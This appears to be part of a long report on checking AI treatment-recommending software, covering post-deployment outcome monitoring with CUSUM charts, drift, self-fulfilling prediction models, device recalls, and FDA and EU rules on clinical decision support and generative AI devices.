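This comparison identifies hazards from the patient's recorded condition and the chosen dose alone, so it doesn't require knowing what would have happened under a different dose. For the same reason, it doesn't show that avoiding these choices would save lives. Doctors probably made some of these choices deliberately. They may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some end-of-life patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages.

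The penalty only discouraged hazardous choices, and the retrained software still made them at 1.9% of decision points. A run-time guard could eliminate the second and fourth hazards by capping the dose, though doctors would need to be able to override it for exceptions. The first and third hazards are failures to treat, so a guard would have to require treatment, which would be wrong for someone receiving only comfort care. Alerting a doctor seems better. Neither the penalty nor a guard deals with hazards that aren't on the list, and Festor and colleagues mention several, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

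### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification has been rare in medicine mainly because proofs take so much skilled work. *Prediction* (2025), an essay on the future of formal verification, notes that even engineers who write medical device software seldom use it. AI is now quickly reducing the work required. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real software projects with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using AI to complete correctness proofs for cryptographic code in production.

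Medical software doesn't seem to have reached this stage by late 2026. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) lists medical device certification among the things cheap proofs would speed up. Runtime Verification, which employs Klaus and colleagues, also promotes formal verification for medical software in *The Future of Safety for Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2026). These are hopes for the technology, and no published AI-written proof appears to cover software that treats patients. Sirman and colleagues report that work like their vancomycin proof still takes a lot of time.

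Even with AI, people also have to check what a theorem means. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct's account of proofs about cryptography, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, because a proof can't guarantee that a formal statement matches what its writers intended. For a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to read a thousand lines of these. A protocol's designers decide how it should behave, but for a drug, someone also has to measure patients to find out whether the equations describe them.

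## Monitoring patients' outcomes after deployment

A trial tests one version of a system at a particular time and place, and a proof relies on equations that may not describe the next patient. Once a hospital is using a system, it can check whether the system still works by following the patients it treats. This takes six steps:

1. Choose an outcome, such as death within 90 days.
2. Collect it for every patient.
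3. Compare the results with what the hospital would expect for such patients.
4. Raise an alarm if they are much worse.
5. Find the cause.
6. Fix, restrict or withdraw the system if it is to blame, and keep monitoring.

### Choosing an outcome

The most important outcomes are often slow to appear. If a hospital treats 20 sepsis patients a week and judges its software by survival at 90 days, it will have treated about 260 patients before it knows whether the first one survived that long. A surrogate outcome, such as an organ-failure score on the second day, is available much sooner, but surrogates have badly misled doctors before.

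In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. People with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by first giving each patient a drug, then randomly assigning those whose extra beats it suppressed to either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

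A hospital that monitored only extra heartbeats would have counted the drugs as a success. It might also have missed the excess deaths, because heart attack survivors are at risk of dying anyway, and a death rate of 8.3% looks alarming mainly when compared with the placebo group's 3.5%.

Lowering blood sugar had a similarly surprising result in the ACCORD trial, which assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive or standard glucose control. HbA1c, the measure of average glucose, fell further in the intensive group, but 257 people in that group died, compared with 203 in the other. A better HbA1c therefore isn't proof of a longer life, though this doesn't mean insulin pumps are dangerous, since the trial's patients and treatments were different.

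Surrogates require extra caution when developers have trained a policy to improve them, but they can still give early warning. If organ-failure scores suddenly worsen, the hospital should investigate without waiting 90 days.

### Missing results and zero counts

Patients who get worse may go to a different hospital, and many others never answer a follow-up call. In the 2025 study at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, researchers got answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Suppose a clinic reaches 400 of its 1,000 patients, and treatment failed for 2% of those 400 but for 7% of the other 600. The clinic would record a failure rate of 2%, when the true rate was 5%.

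Complete records with no cases of a harm also don't prove that the treatment never causes it. If the harm affects each patient with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if none of *n* patients has suffered the harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this *rule of three* whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. The rule works for groups of more than 30 patients.

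Seeing no cases of a harm in 1,000 patients rules out only rates above 0.3%. If the system then treats 100,000 people, up to 300 of them could suffer that harm.

The rule also holds only if staff notice every case. If they miss half, a thousand records with no reported cases exclude only rates above 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before accepting a count of zero.

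### Adding up the evidence

Some sepsis patients die whatever the treatment, so the hospital has to find out whether more are dying than expected, preferably before many more patients are harmed. A standard tool for this is the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factories, and hospitals have since used it to monitor surgeons.

Suppose treatment normally fails for 2% of patients, roughly the rate in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, and a clinic wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. The chart starts at zero. After each patient, the clinic adds a score, and if the total is negative, resets it to zero:

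new total = max(0, old total + score)

- score for a failure: ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = +0.693
- score for a success: ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.0206

Each score is the logarithm of how many times more likely that result would be at a failure rate of 4% than at 2%. The clinic raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 4. One failure raises the total from zero to 0.69, and it takes 34 successes in a row to bring it back to zero. Seven failures among 48 consecutive patients would raise the alarm, as would 15 among 325.

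*Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgical performance, explains that resetting the total to zero prevents earlier good results from hiding a later rise in failures. Without the reset, a thousand patients at the normal failure rate would bring the total down to about −6. If the failure rate then doubled, the alarm would come after about 1,300 more patients instead of 400.

The figure of 400 comes from a standard approximation. At a failure rate of 4%, the total rises by an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 per patient. At 2%, the average score is −0.0063. For a threshold *h*:

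- average patients until the alarm, if the rate has doubled: (*h* − 1 + e⁻ʰ) ÷ 0.0079
- average patients between false alarms, if it hasn't: (eʰ − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.0063

These formulas are a simplified form of Siegmund's 1985 formula, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) also uses because it is easy to calculate. With a threshold of 4, they predict an alarm after roughly 400 patients and a false alarm about once every 8,000 patients.

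| Threshold | Patients until a true alarm | Patients between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 380 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 510 | 22,000 |

A failure usually takes the total past the threshold rather than exactly to it, and the simplified formulas leave this out. With it included, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 4 would be closer to one in 10,000.

Raising the threshold by one delays a true alarm by about 125 patients but makes false alarms about three times rarer. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes the general pattern, in which the delay grows in proportion to the threshold and the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The longer delay means that more failures occur before anyone investigates.

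At a threshold of 4, about eight patients would suffer an avoidable failure before the alarm. Delayed results increase that number. A clinic that treats 20 patients a week and waits 90 days for each result would get the alarm after about 33 weeks. By then it would have treated about 660 patients at the higher failure rate, and about 13 would have had avoidable failures. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes alternative charts that use the time of each failure, so the clinic needn't wait until day 90 to count a death on day three.

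The chart is also much slower to detect small changes. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the chart needs roughly 1,000 patients to detect the increase. A clinic could monitor more outcomes to catch other problems, but ten separate charts with the same threshold would produce a false alarm about every 800 patients.

### Allowing for sicker patients

A chart that assumes the same 2% risk for everyone will raise an alarm if the clinic simply starts seeing sicker patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this by basing each score on the patient's own risk before treatment. They used records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, where the estimated risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The chart rose by 0.67 when a patient with the lowest risk died, but by only 0.26 when a much sicker patient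 died.

In their data, 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% of patients overall, and an unadjusted chart made the trainees look substantially better than their colleagues. But the trainees operated only on straightforward cases, and when serious difficulties arose, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. Adjusting for patients' preoperative risk can't correct for these reassigned cases. A hospital could make the same mistake with an AI system if it counted only the patients whose doctors followed the system's advice to the end.

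The risk estimates can also be wrong. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon can exaggerate how ill patients are, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than expected. Software that helps write the notes might have the same effect by prompting doctors to record more illnesses, even if nobody intended it.

### From an alarm to a cause

A CUSUM can show that more patients have died than expected, but not why. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths that led to the alarm. The clinician may find an obvious mistake, such as an overdose. If all the treatment plans look reasonable, the clinician can't tell which patients would have survived under different ones.

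The date when the total was last at zero is a rough estimate of when the problem began. The hospital can compare it with the dates of software updates, new laboratory equipment, staff shortages and changes to guidelines. If several of these happened in the same month, the chart can't distinguish between them as possible causes.

One possible cause is *drift*, a change in patients, practice or software that makes earlier test results a poor guide. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a hospital starts admitting older people. In concept drift, the same measurements come to predict different outcomes, for example because a new treatment makes a once-deadly condition survivable.

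Researchers have measured drift mostly in models that make predictions. In 2017, Davis and colleagues reported on models that predicted sudden kidney damage. They had trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. At the end, the models still ranked patients by risk well, but they had increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem, and a rule such as "treat if the risk exceeds 10%" would have applied to more and more people who didn't need treatment.

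Drift can also be sudden. Wong and colleagues found that when COVID-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, daily alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts that April because so many seemed spurious.

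Measuring drift in a treatment policy is harder, because no later event shows which dose was right. But a hospital can monitor the policy's inputs and recommendations without waiting for outcomes. If the share of patients for whom it recommends the maximum vasopressor dose triples in a week, an engineer can look for the cause the same day, such as a faulty blood pressure feed or sicker patients on the ward.

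### Predictions that treatment changes

Many hospitals monitor whether a model's predictions are accurate, but this can be misleading if doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of dying, doctors treat them urgently, and only ten die. The model's estimate now looks three times too high, although its warnings may have saved 20 lives. If someone retrains it on these records without allowing for the treatment, the new version will rate such patients as low-risk, and doctors may stop treating them urgently. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective had learned from records with the same flaw.

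A treatment policy based on a model's predictions can harm patients and still make those predictions look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare people the side effects, the hospital now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people who benefited most.

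The table adds invented figures, with the same number of patients of each type. The AUC here is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, in which the model ranks the survivor higher. Ties count as half.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

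The model predicted that people with fast-growing tumours would die sooner, and withholding treatment made this prediction more accurate. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more people in every 200 had died.

The AUC can also rise when a model helps patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and the model led it to treat people with a good prognosis, the AUC could rise because they lived even longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore say that nobody can interpret a change in accuracy without knowing how the hospital treated patients before. They also prove that if a model's predicted risks are correct both before and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or they have changed treatment only for people whose outcomes don't depend on it. Their proofs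 cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. The warning surely applies more widely.

Systems that recommend treatment have the same problem. A hospital can check the predicted risk only for the plan a patient received, and that prediction could be accurate even if another plan would have been better. Monitoring should therefore focus on how patients fare and which treatments they get, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

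### Reports of harm and recalls

Regulators also learn about problems from individual reports. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that may involve their devices.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret reports of problems with a medical device. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons locate their instruments during sinus operations. In about three years on the market, it was the subject of seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that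 the AI caused any injury. The increase in reports could mean that the device became more dangerous, that more surgeons used it, or that people reported problems more often.

Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The database doesn't record how often people use each product, and the manufacturers of these two may just have reported more diligently, so the counts don't show that they are the worst devices. Neither of the two reported deaths had a known connection to the device. All of the reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date.

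The main problem is that some faults are visible only across a group of patients, and better forms would not solve it. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but no single result proves it. Likewise, if a treatment policy doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%, half of the failures would have happened anyway, and a doctor who sees one has no particular reason to report the software.

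Recalls are somewhat more informative, because someone has decided that a device needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43.4% began within a year of FDA clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

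*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalls among 903 devices, with a median delay of 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other differences, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Clinical studies may prevent recalls, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the raw percentages.

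Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries and the FDA's reports. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no problem in either source. Some reports may have used a different product name, but it seems a device can need recalling even when no one has reported harm.

According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, AI devices have lower rates of recalls and adverse events than other devices cleared by the same route. They may be safer, or their failures may be harder to see. About three-quarters of the devices in the study by Ren and colleagues were for radiology, so we can learn little from these figures about software that chooses treatments. There is also little trial evidence to compare monitoring results with. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*,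 searched trial registries and publications and found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

### Keeping a comparison group

In 2025 the FDA asked for ideas on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Medical Device Network, 2025). It is probably most useful to keep a comparison group. If deaths fall after a hospital installs a system, the reason could be the system, a mild winter or a new antibiotic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore propose randomly choosing which caregivers have access to a model, then comparing outcomes between their patients and those of caregivers without access.

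A hospital could continue the randomized comparison after the original trial, for instance by giving a random 10% of patients ordinary care. To detect a doubling of failures from 2% to 4% with 80% power, it would need about 4,700 patients, 470 of them in the comparison group. An even split would need only about 2,300, but half of them would go without the system. The CUSUM chart needs about 400 because it treats the normal failure rate of 2% as known. If that rate has changed, the chart may give a false alarm or miss a real problem, whereas changes such as winter or a new antibiotic would affect both groups in a randomized comparison. It makes sense to use the chart to detect a rise in failures quickly and the comparison group to help find out whether the system is responsible.

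Doctors may object to withholding a system that a trial has shown to be beneficial. The hospital could then compare the new version with the previous one, so that every patient gets a tested version. As in a trial, assigning versions to doctors instead of patients would help keep the two groups separate.

Staggered rollout is easier to accept because every ward eventually gets the system. The hospital introduces it in one ward at a time, in random order. If failures rise from 2% to 3% both in the first ward and in the wards still waiting, the system probably didn't cause the increase. Once every ward has the system, there are no wards left for comparison, so the hospital can't use this method to detect drift the following year.

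### Monitoring one patient

Comparison groups protect future patients more than the person receiving treatment now. To protect the current patient, doctors can set a *stopping rule* before treatment begins. They decide what to measure, how often to measure it, which result would make them stop, and what they would do instead. For example, doctors might test the kidney function of a patient on vancomycin every day, and plan to stop the drug and call a specialist if the result worsens by 50%.

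Such a rule doesn't require anyone to understand how the system chose the dose or to know how the patient would have done on a different one. It works best when harm develops gradually and the treatment wears off quickly, as with insulin. It is much less useful for a cancer vaccine, because withholding further doses doesn't remove what the patient has already received.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If a test wrongly signals harm 2% of the time, a patient tested every day for two weeks has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁴), assuming the errors are independent. Repeating the test before stopping treatment would prevent most of these, but cause a short delay.

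The measurement must also reveal the harm. The doctors in CAST monitored individual patients and continued a drug only if heart recordings showed that it was suppressing the extra beats. A rule based on those recordings would have kept patients on the drugs that were killing some of them.

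## How regulators classify software that recommends treatment

How the law classifies software largely determines how much evidence anyone demands for its treatment policy, before or after it goes on sale. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, but software that advises doctors can fall outside device law if the doctors can check the basis of its advice themselves.

### The American test

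In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the Act. Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
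3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the first criterion, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a glucose sensor count as a pattern. The software in an automated insulin pump is therefore a device, however simple its equations. The third criterion excludes software for patients, so an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take with a meal is also a device.

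The fourth criterion matters most for opaque systems. The FDA recommends that makers state in plain language who the software is for, which inputs it uses, how they developed it, which patients the data came from and what clinical studies found. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if its workings are a trade secret. But disclosure is not enough for urgent decisions, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation.

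### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, one of the main changes was that FDA now reads the third criterion less strictly, to allow software that gives a single recommendation.

Such software still fails the third criterion, so it is legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The agency could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

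The scope of the exception is unclear. Read strictly, it covers only cases where the right choice is fairly obvious, which excludes a close decision between fluid and a vasopressor. But one of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Several antibiotics would often be reasonable for such a patient. If developers can decide for themselves that only one is appropriate, the exception could cover a lot of software.

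FDA also stopped considering urgency under the third criterion, but Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, confirm that it still counts under the fourth. The new exception waives only the third, so urgency can still disqualify software. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can qualify, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't.

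The table gives some of FDA's own examples, taken from the guidance and from Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of it.

| What the software does | Is it a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for heart failure from guidelines | No, if a doctor can review the basis | Offers options from accepted sources |
| Recommends one antibiotic from the patient's history | Yes, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | Only one option is appropriate |
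| Ranks depression treatments without giving the full study reports | Yes | Doctor can't review the basis |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Yes | Specific and urgent |
| Plans radiotherapy from scans | Yes | Analyses images and directs treatment |

The AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device too. It recommends specific doses for patients who may deteriorate within hours, so it would probably fail the third and fourth criteria.

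McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Among treatment software, the changes mainly help products that advise on decisions a doctor has time to consider.

### Whether an opaque system can pass

One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has enough time to consider its advice. FDA still counts it as a device because the makers don't properly disclose which information it uses, they don't give enough detail about the training and test data, and the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

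A developer could fix all three without making the model easier to understand, by listing the inputs, publishing details of the data and adding a second algorithm that identifies the most influential variables. In its guidance, the FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a description of the general approach, so it evidently doesn't expect doctors to follow every step of the computation.

Such a display could satisfy the test in form only, because an added explanation or a language model's written reasons may not reflect what drove the recommendation. A doctor could agree with every reason on the screen and still not know why the software chose the drug.

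FDA's guidance partly anticipates this. It says doctors should see how the logic applied to the individual patient, and that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. It also discusses automation bias. But a usability test can show that doctors understand an explanation without showing that the explanation is true. To check whether it is true, a developer would have to change the inputs that the explanation names and see whether the recommendation changes, and the guidance doesn't call for this.

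A rationale is easier to trust when the doctor can check it independently of the software. In another of FDA's examples, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs, identifies the clinical studies that best match the patient, and provides the full reports. The doctor can read those studies and judge whether they support the top-ranked drug. Reading the studies helps much less when a policy's recommendation goes beyond published research.

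The test can also produce a perverse result. A system that can't show its reasoning is a device, and FDA will review it even if it did well in a randomised trial. A system that hasn't been tested in a trial may avoid review if it gives doctors a rationale they can check. That is reasonable if doctors do check, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest that they often miss mistakes.

### Routes to market and approved changes

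Companies need FDA's permission to sell most devices that pose more than a low risk. DataGuidance lists three routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, a company can file a *de novo* request. For a device similar to one already on the market, it can file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the two are substantially equivalent. A 510(k) often doesn't require a clinical trial, so FDA clearance alone is weak evidence that a device improves patients' health.

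It is unclear whether FDA has authorised any device based on generative AI, which includes language models. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA gave 510(k) clearance in December 2025 to an UpDoc product that includes a language model. The two sources may be using different definitions. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the language model may not make the medical decisions.

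A major update to a device normally requires another submission. A *predetermined change control plan* removes this requirement for changes FDA has agreed to in advance. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then release an update that stays within the plan and passes the tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

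Such a plan suits software that reads X-rays, because the maker can test each update on images with known diagnoses. There is no equivalent set of correct answers for testing a treatment policy, and the estimates from old records are often too unreliable to replace one. A plan could instead limit how many patients would get different advice after an update.

That limit should apply to the total change since the version that went through a trial. If each update is allowed to change the treatment plans of 1% of patients from the previous version, ten updates could change the plans of up to 10% of patients without breaking the limit.

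Generative AI makes it harder to write a change plan. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a product's behaviour can change with its underlying model, its instructions or the documents it searches, and that makers may be unable to specify all these changes in advance. If another company owns the model, the device maker may not control when it changes.

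### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate these devices. According to FDA's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers.

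The paper suggests rating the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision or entirely by itself.

In the examples Innolitics gives from the paper, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone how to adjust their background insulin is high-risk even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

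The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. According to Hall Render, advice can direct a patient to act without using the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can start with general information and gradually turn into instructions. According to Innolitics, software for patients may count as riskier because patients can't check its output.

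The two axes are a sensible starting point. They resemble Zhao's proposal to demand more evidence for actions that are immediate or hard to reverse. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to FDA's existing device classes. The paper also doesn't settle which functions are devices, so a developer can place its product on both axes and still not know whether it needs FDA's permission.

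### Testing software as if it were a doctor

Testing ordinary software on a representative sample of inputs can be practical, but a language model can receive almost anything as input. FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, similar to how doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing boards test knowledge and judgement, then watch new doctors work under supervision, rather than testing them on every situation they could meet.

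For software, the first stage would be benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten areas that FDA might test, including whether the software recognises emergencies, indicates when its answers are uncertain, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers to rephrased questions. Makers would set the pass mark in advance and test the finished product, since the underlying model may behave differently once a company adds its own instructions and limits.

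The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside real care
- testing it with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers on real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That seems reasonable for software that explains a test result, but much less so for a policy that chooses between treatments. The first four methods can show that the policy's advice looks sensible, but not how patients fare when treated as it recommends.

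The comparison with doctors also has limits. Examiners can leave a lot untested because a doctor who passes an exam has spent years with patients and shares most people's common sense. They can't assume the same of a language model, which may calculate a difficult dose correctly and then make a mistake that no student would make.

A device's score also depends on what counts as a good answer. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the paper's suggestion that FDA might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice." A panel can identify an overdose, but its preference between two reasonable treatments may be wrong. If devices were scored by agreement with the panel, a policy that chose a better treatment than the panel for 20 of 100 patients and agreed with it on the rest would score 80%, while a model that copied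 the panel would score 100%.

FDA is also open to language models as graders, provided they are as independent as human graders would have to be. Innolitics explains that they must be independent of both the device maker and the company behind the underlying model. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A maker could reduce this problem by having clinicians check a random sample of the grades, including cases where the grader found nothing wrong.

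### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring after it goes on sale.

Innolitics argues strongly for requiring less study before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward. A study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and may cost so much that a small company runs out of money before it can sell anything. Monitoring continues as the software changes and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics advises companies that would benefit from lower costs before launch, and its author proposed the same trade to FDA in 2024, but the point about unexpected failures is good.

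Whether the trade is safe depends on how common the harm is and how quickly it appears. Suppose a new policy doubles treatment failures from 2% to 4%, and each patient's result takes 90 days to arrive. A randomised trial with about 1,140 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 23 patients would have an avoidable failure. If the company instead launched the software nationally and it advised on 1,000 patients a day, 90,000 people would start treatment before the first results arrived, and about 1,800 of them would have an avoidable failure.

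A gradual launch would prevent much of this harm. For example, the company could pause at 2,000 patients until their results are in. But even a large trial will usually miss very rare harms, so finding those depends on monitoring after launch.

The paper mentions monitoring the software by repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of its outputs, and watching for drift. These checks could find a faulty update within days, but all three could miss a policy that consistently recommends a plausible, inferior treatment. Detecting that requires data on patients' outcomes, preferably with a comparison group.

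FDA may also be unwilling or unable to make the trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that FDA has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, says the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

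### How people responded

FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The advice from patients, healthcare providers and companies varied widely.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants FDA to refine them. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products or discourage investment, and it asks FDA to make patient safety and clinicians' oversight central. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Both positions fit either a strict or a lenient system, since the dispute is mostly about how much evidence each level of risk requires.

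Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. She holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working, but has seen that they don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight even if their makers don't market them for health.

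Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, said that until the FDA clarifies what it wants, many companies are concentrating on products that don't trigger device rules. The boundary of device law therefore affects which products companies build, and some may work on showing doctors a rationale instead of testing whether patients benefit.

FDA suggests confidential files on the general-purpose models inside medical products, to encourage companies to share more about their models. A developer could voluntarily describe a model's training data, its known failures and how updates will be announced, and device makers could refer FDA to the file. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying that model developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

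### Europe, Britain and China

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It belongs in class III if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation has no exemption like the American one for advice that a doctor can review. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's compliance, including its clinical evidence. The maker must also monitor the device after sale.

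The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need this outside assessment. Makers must design the system so that people can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act also creates a right to an explanation, but for a separate list of uses that includes triage of emergency patients and not treatment software in general. Most patients therefore couldn't use it to ask why a system chose their drug.

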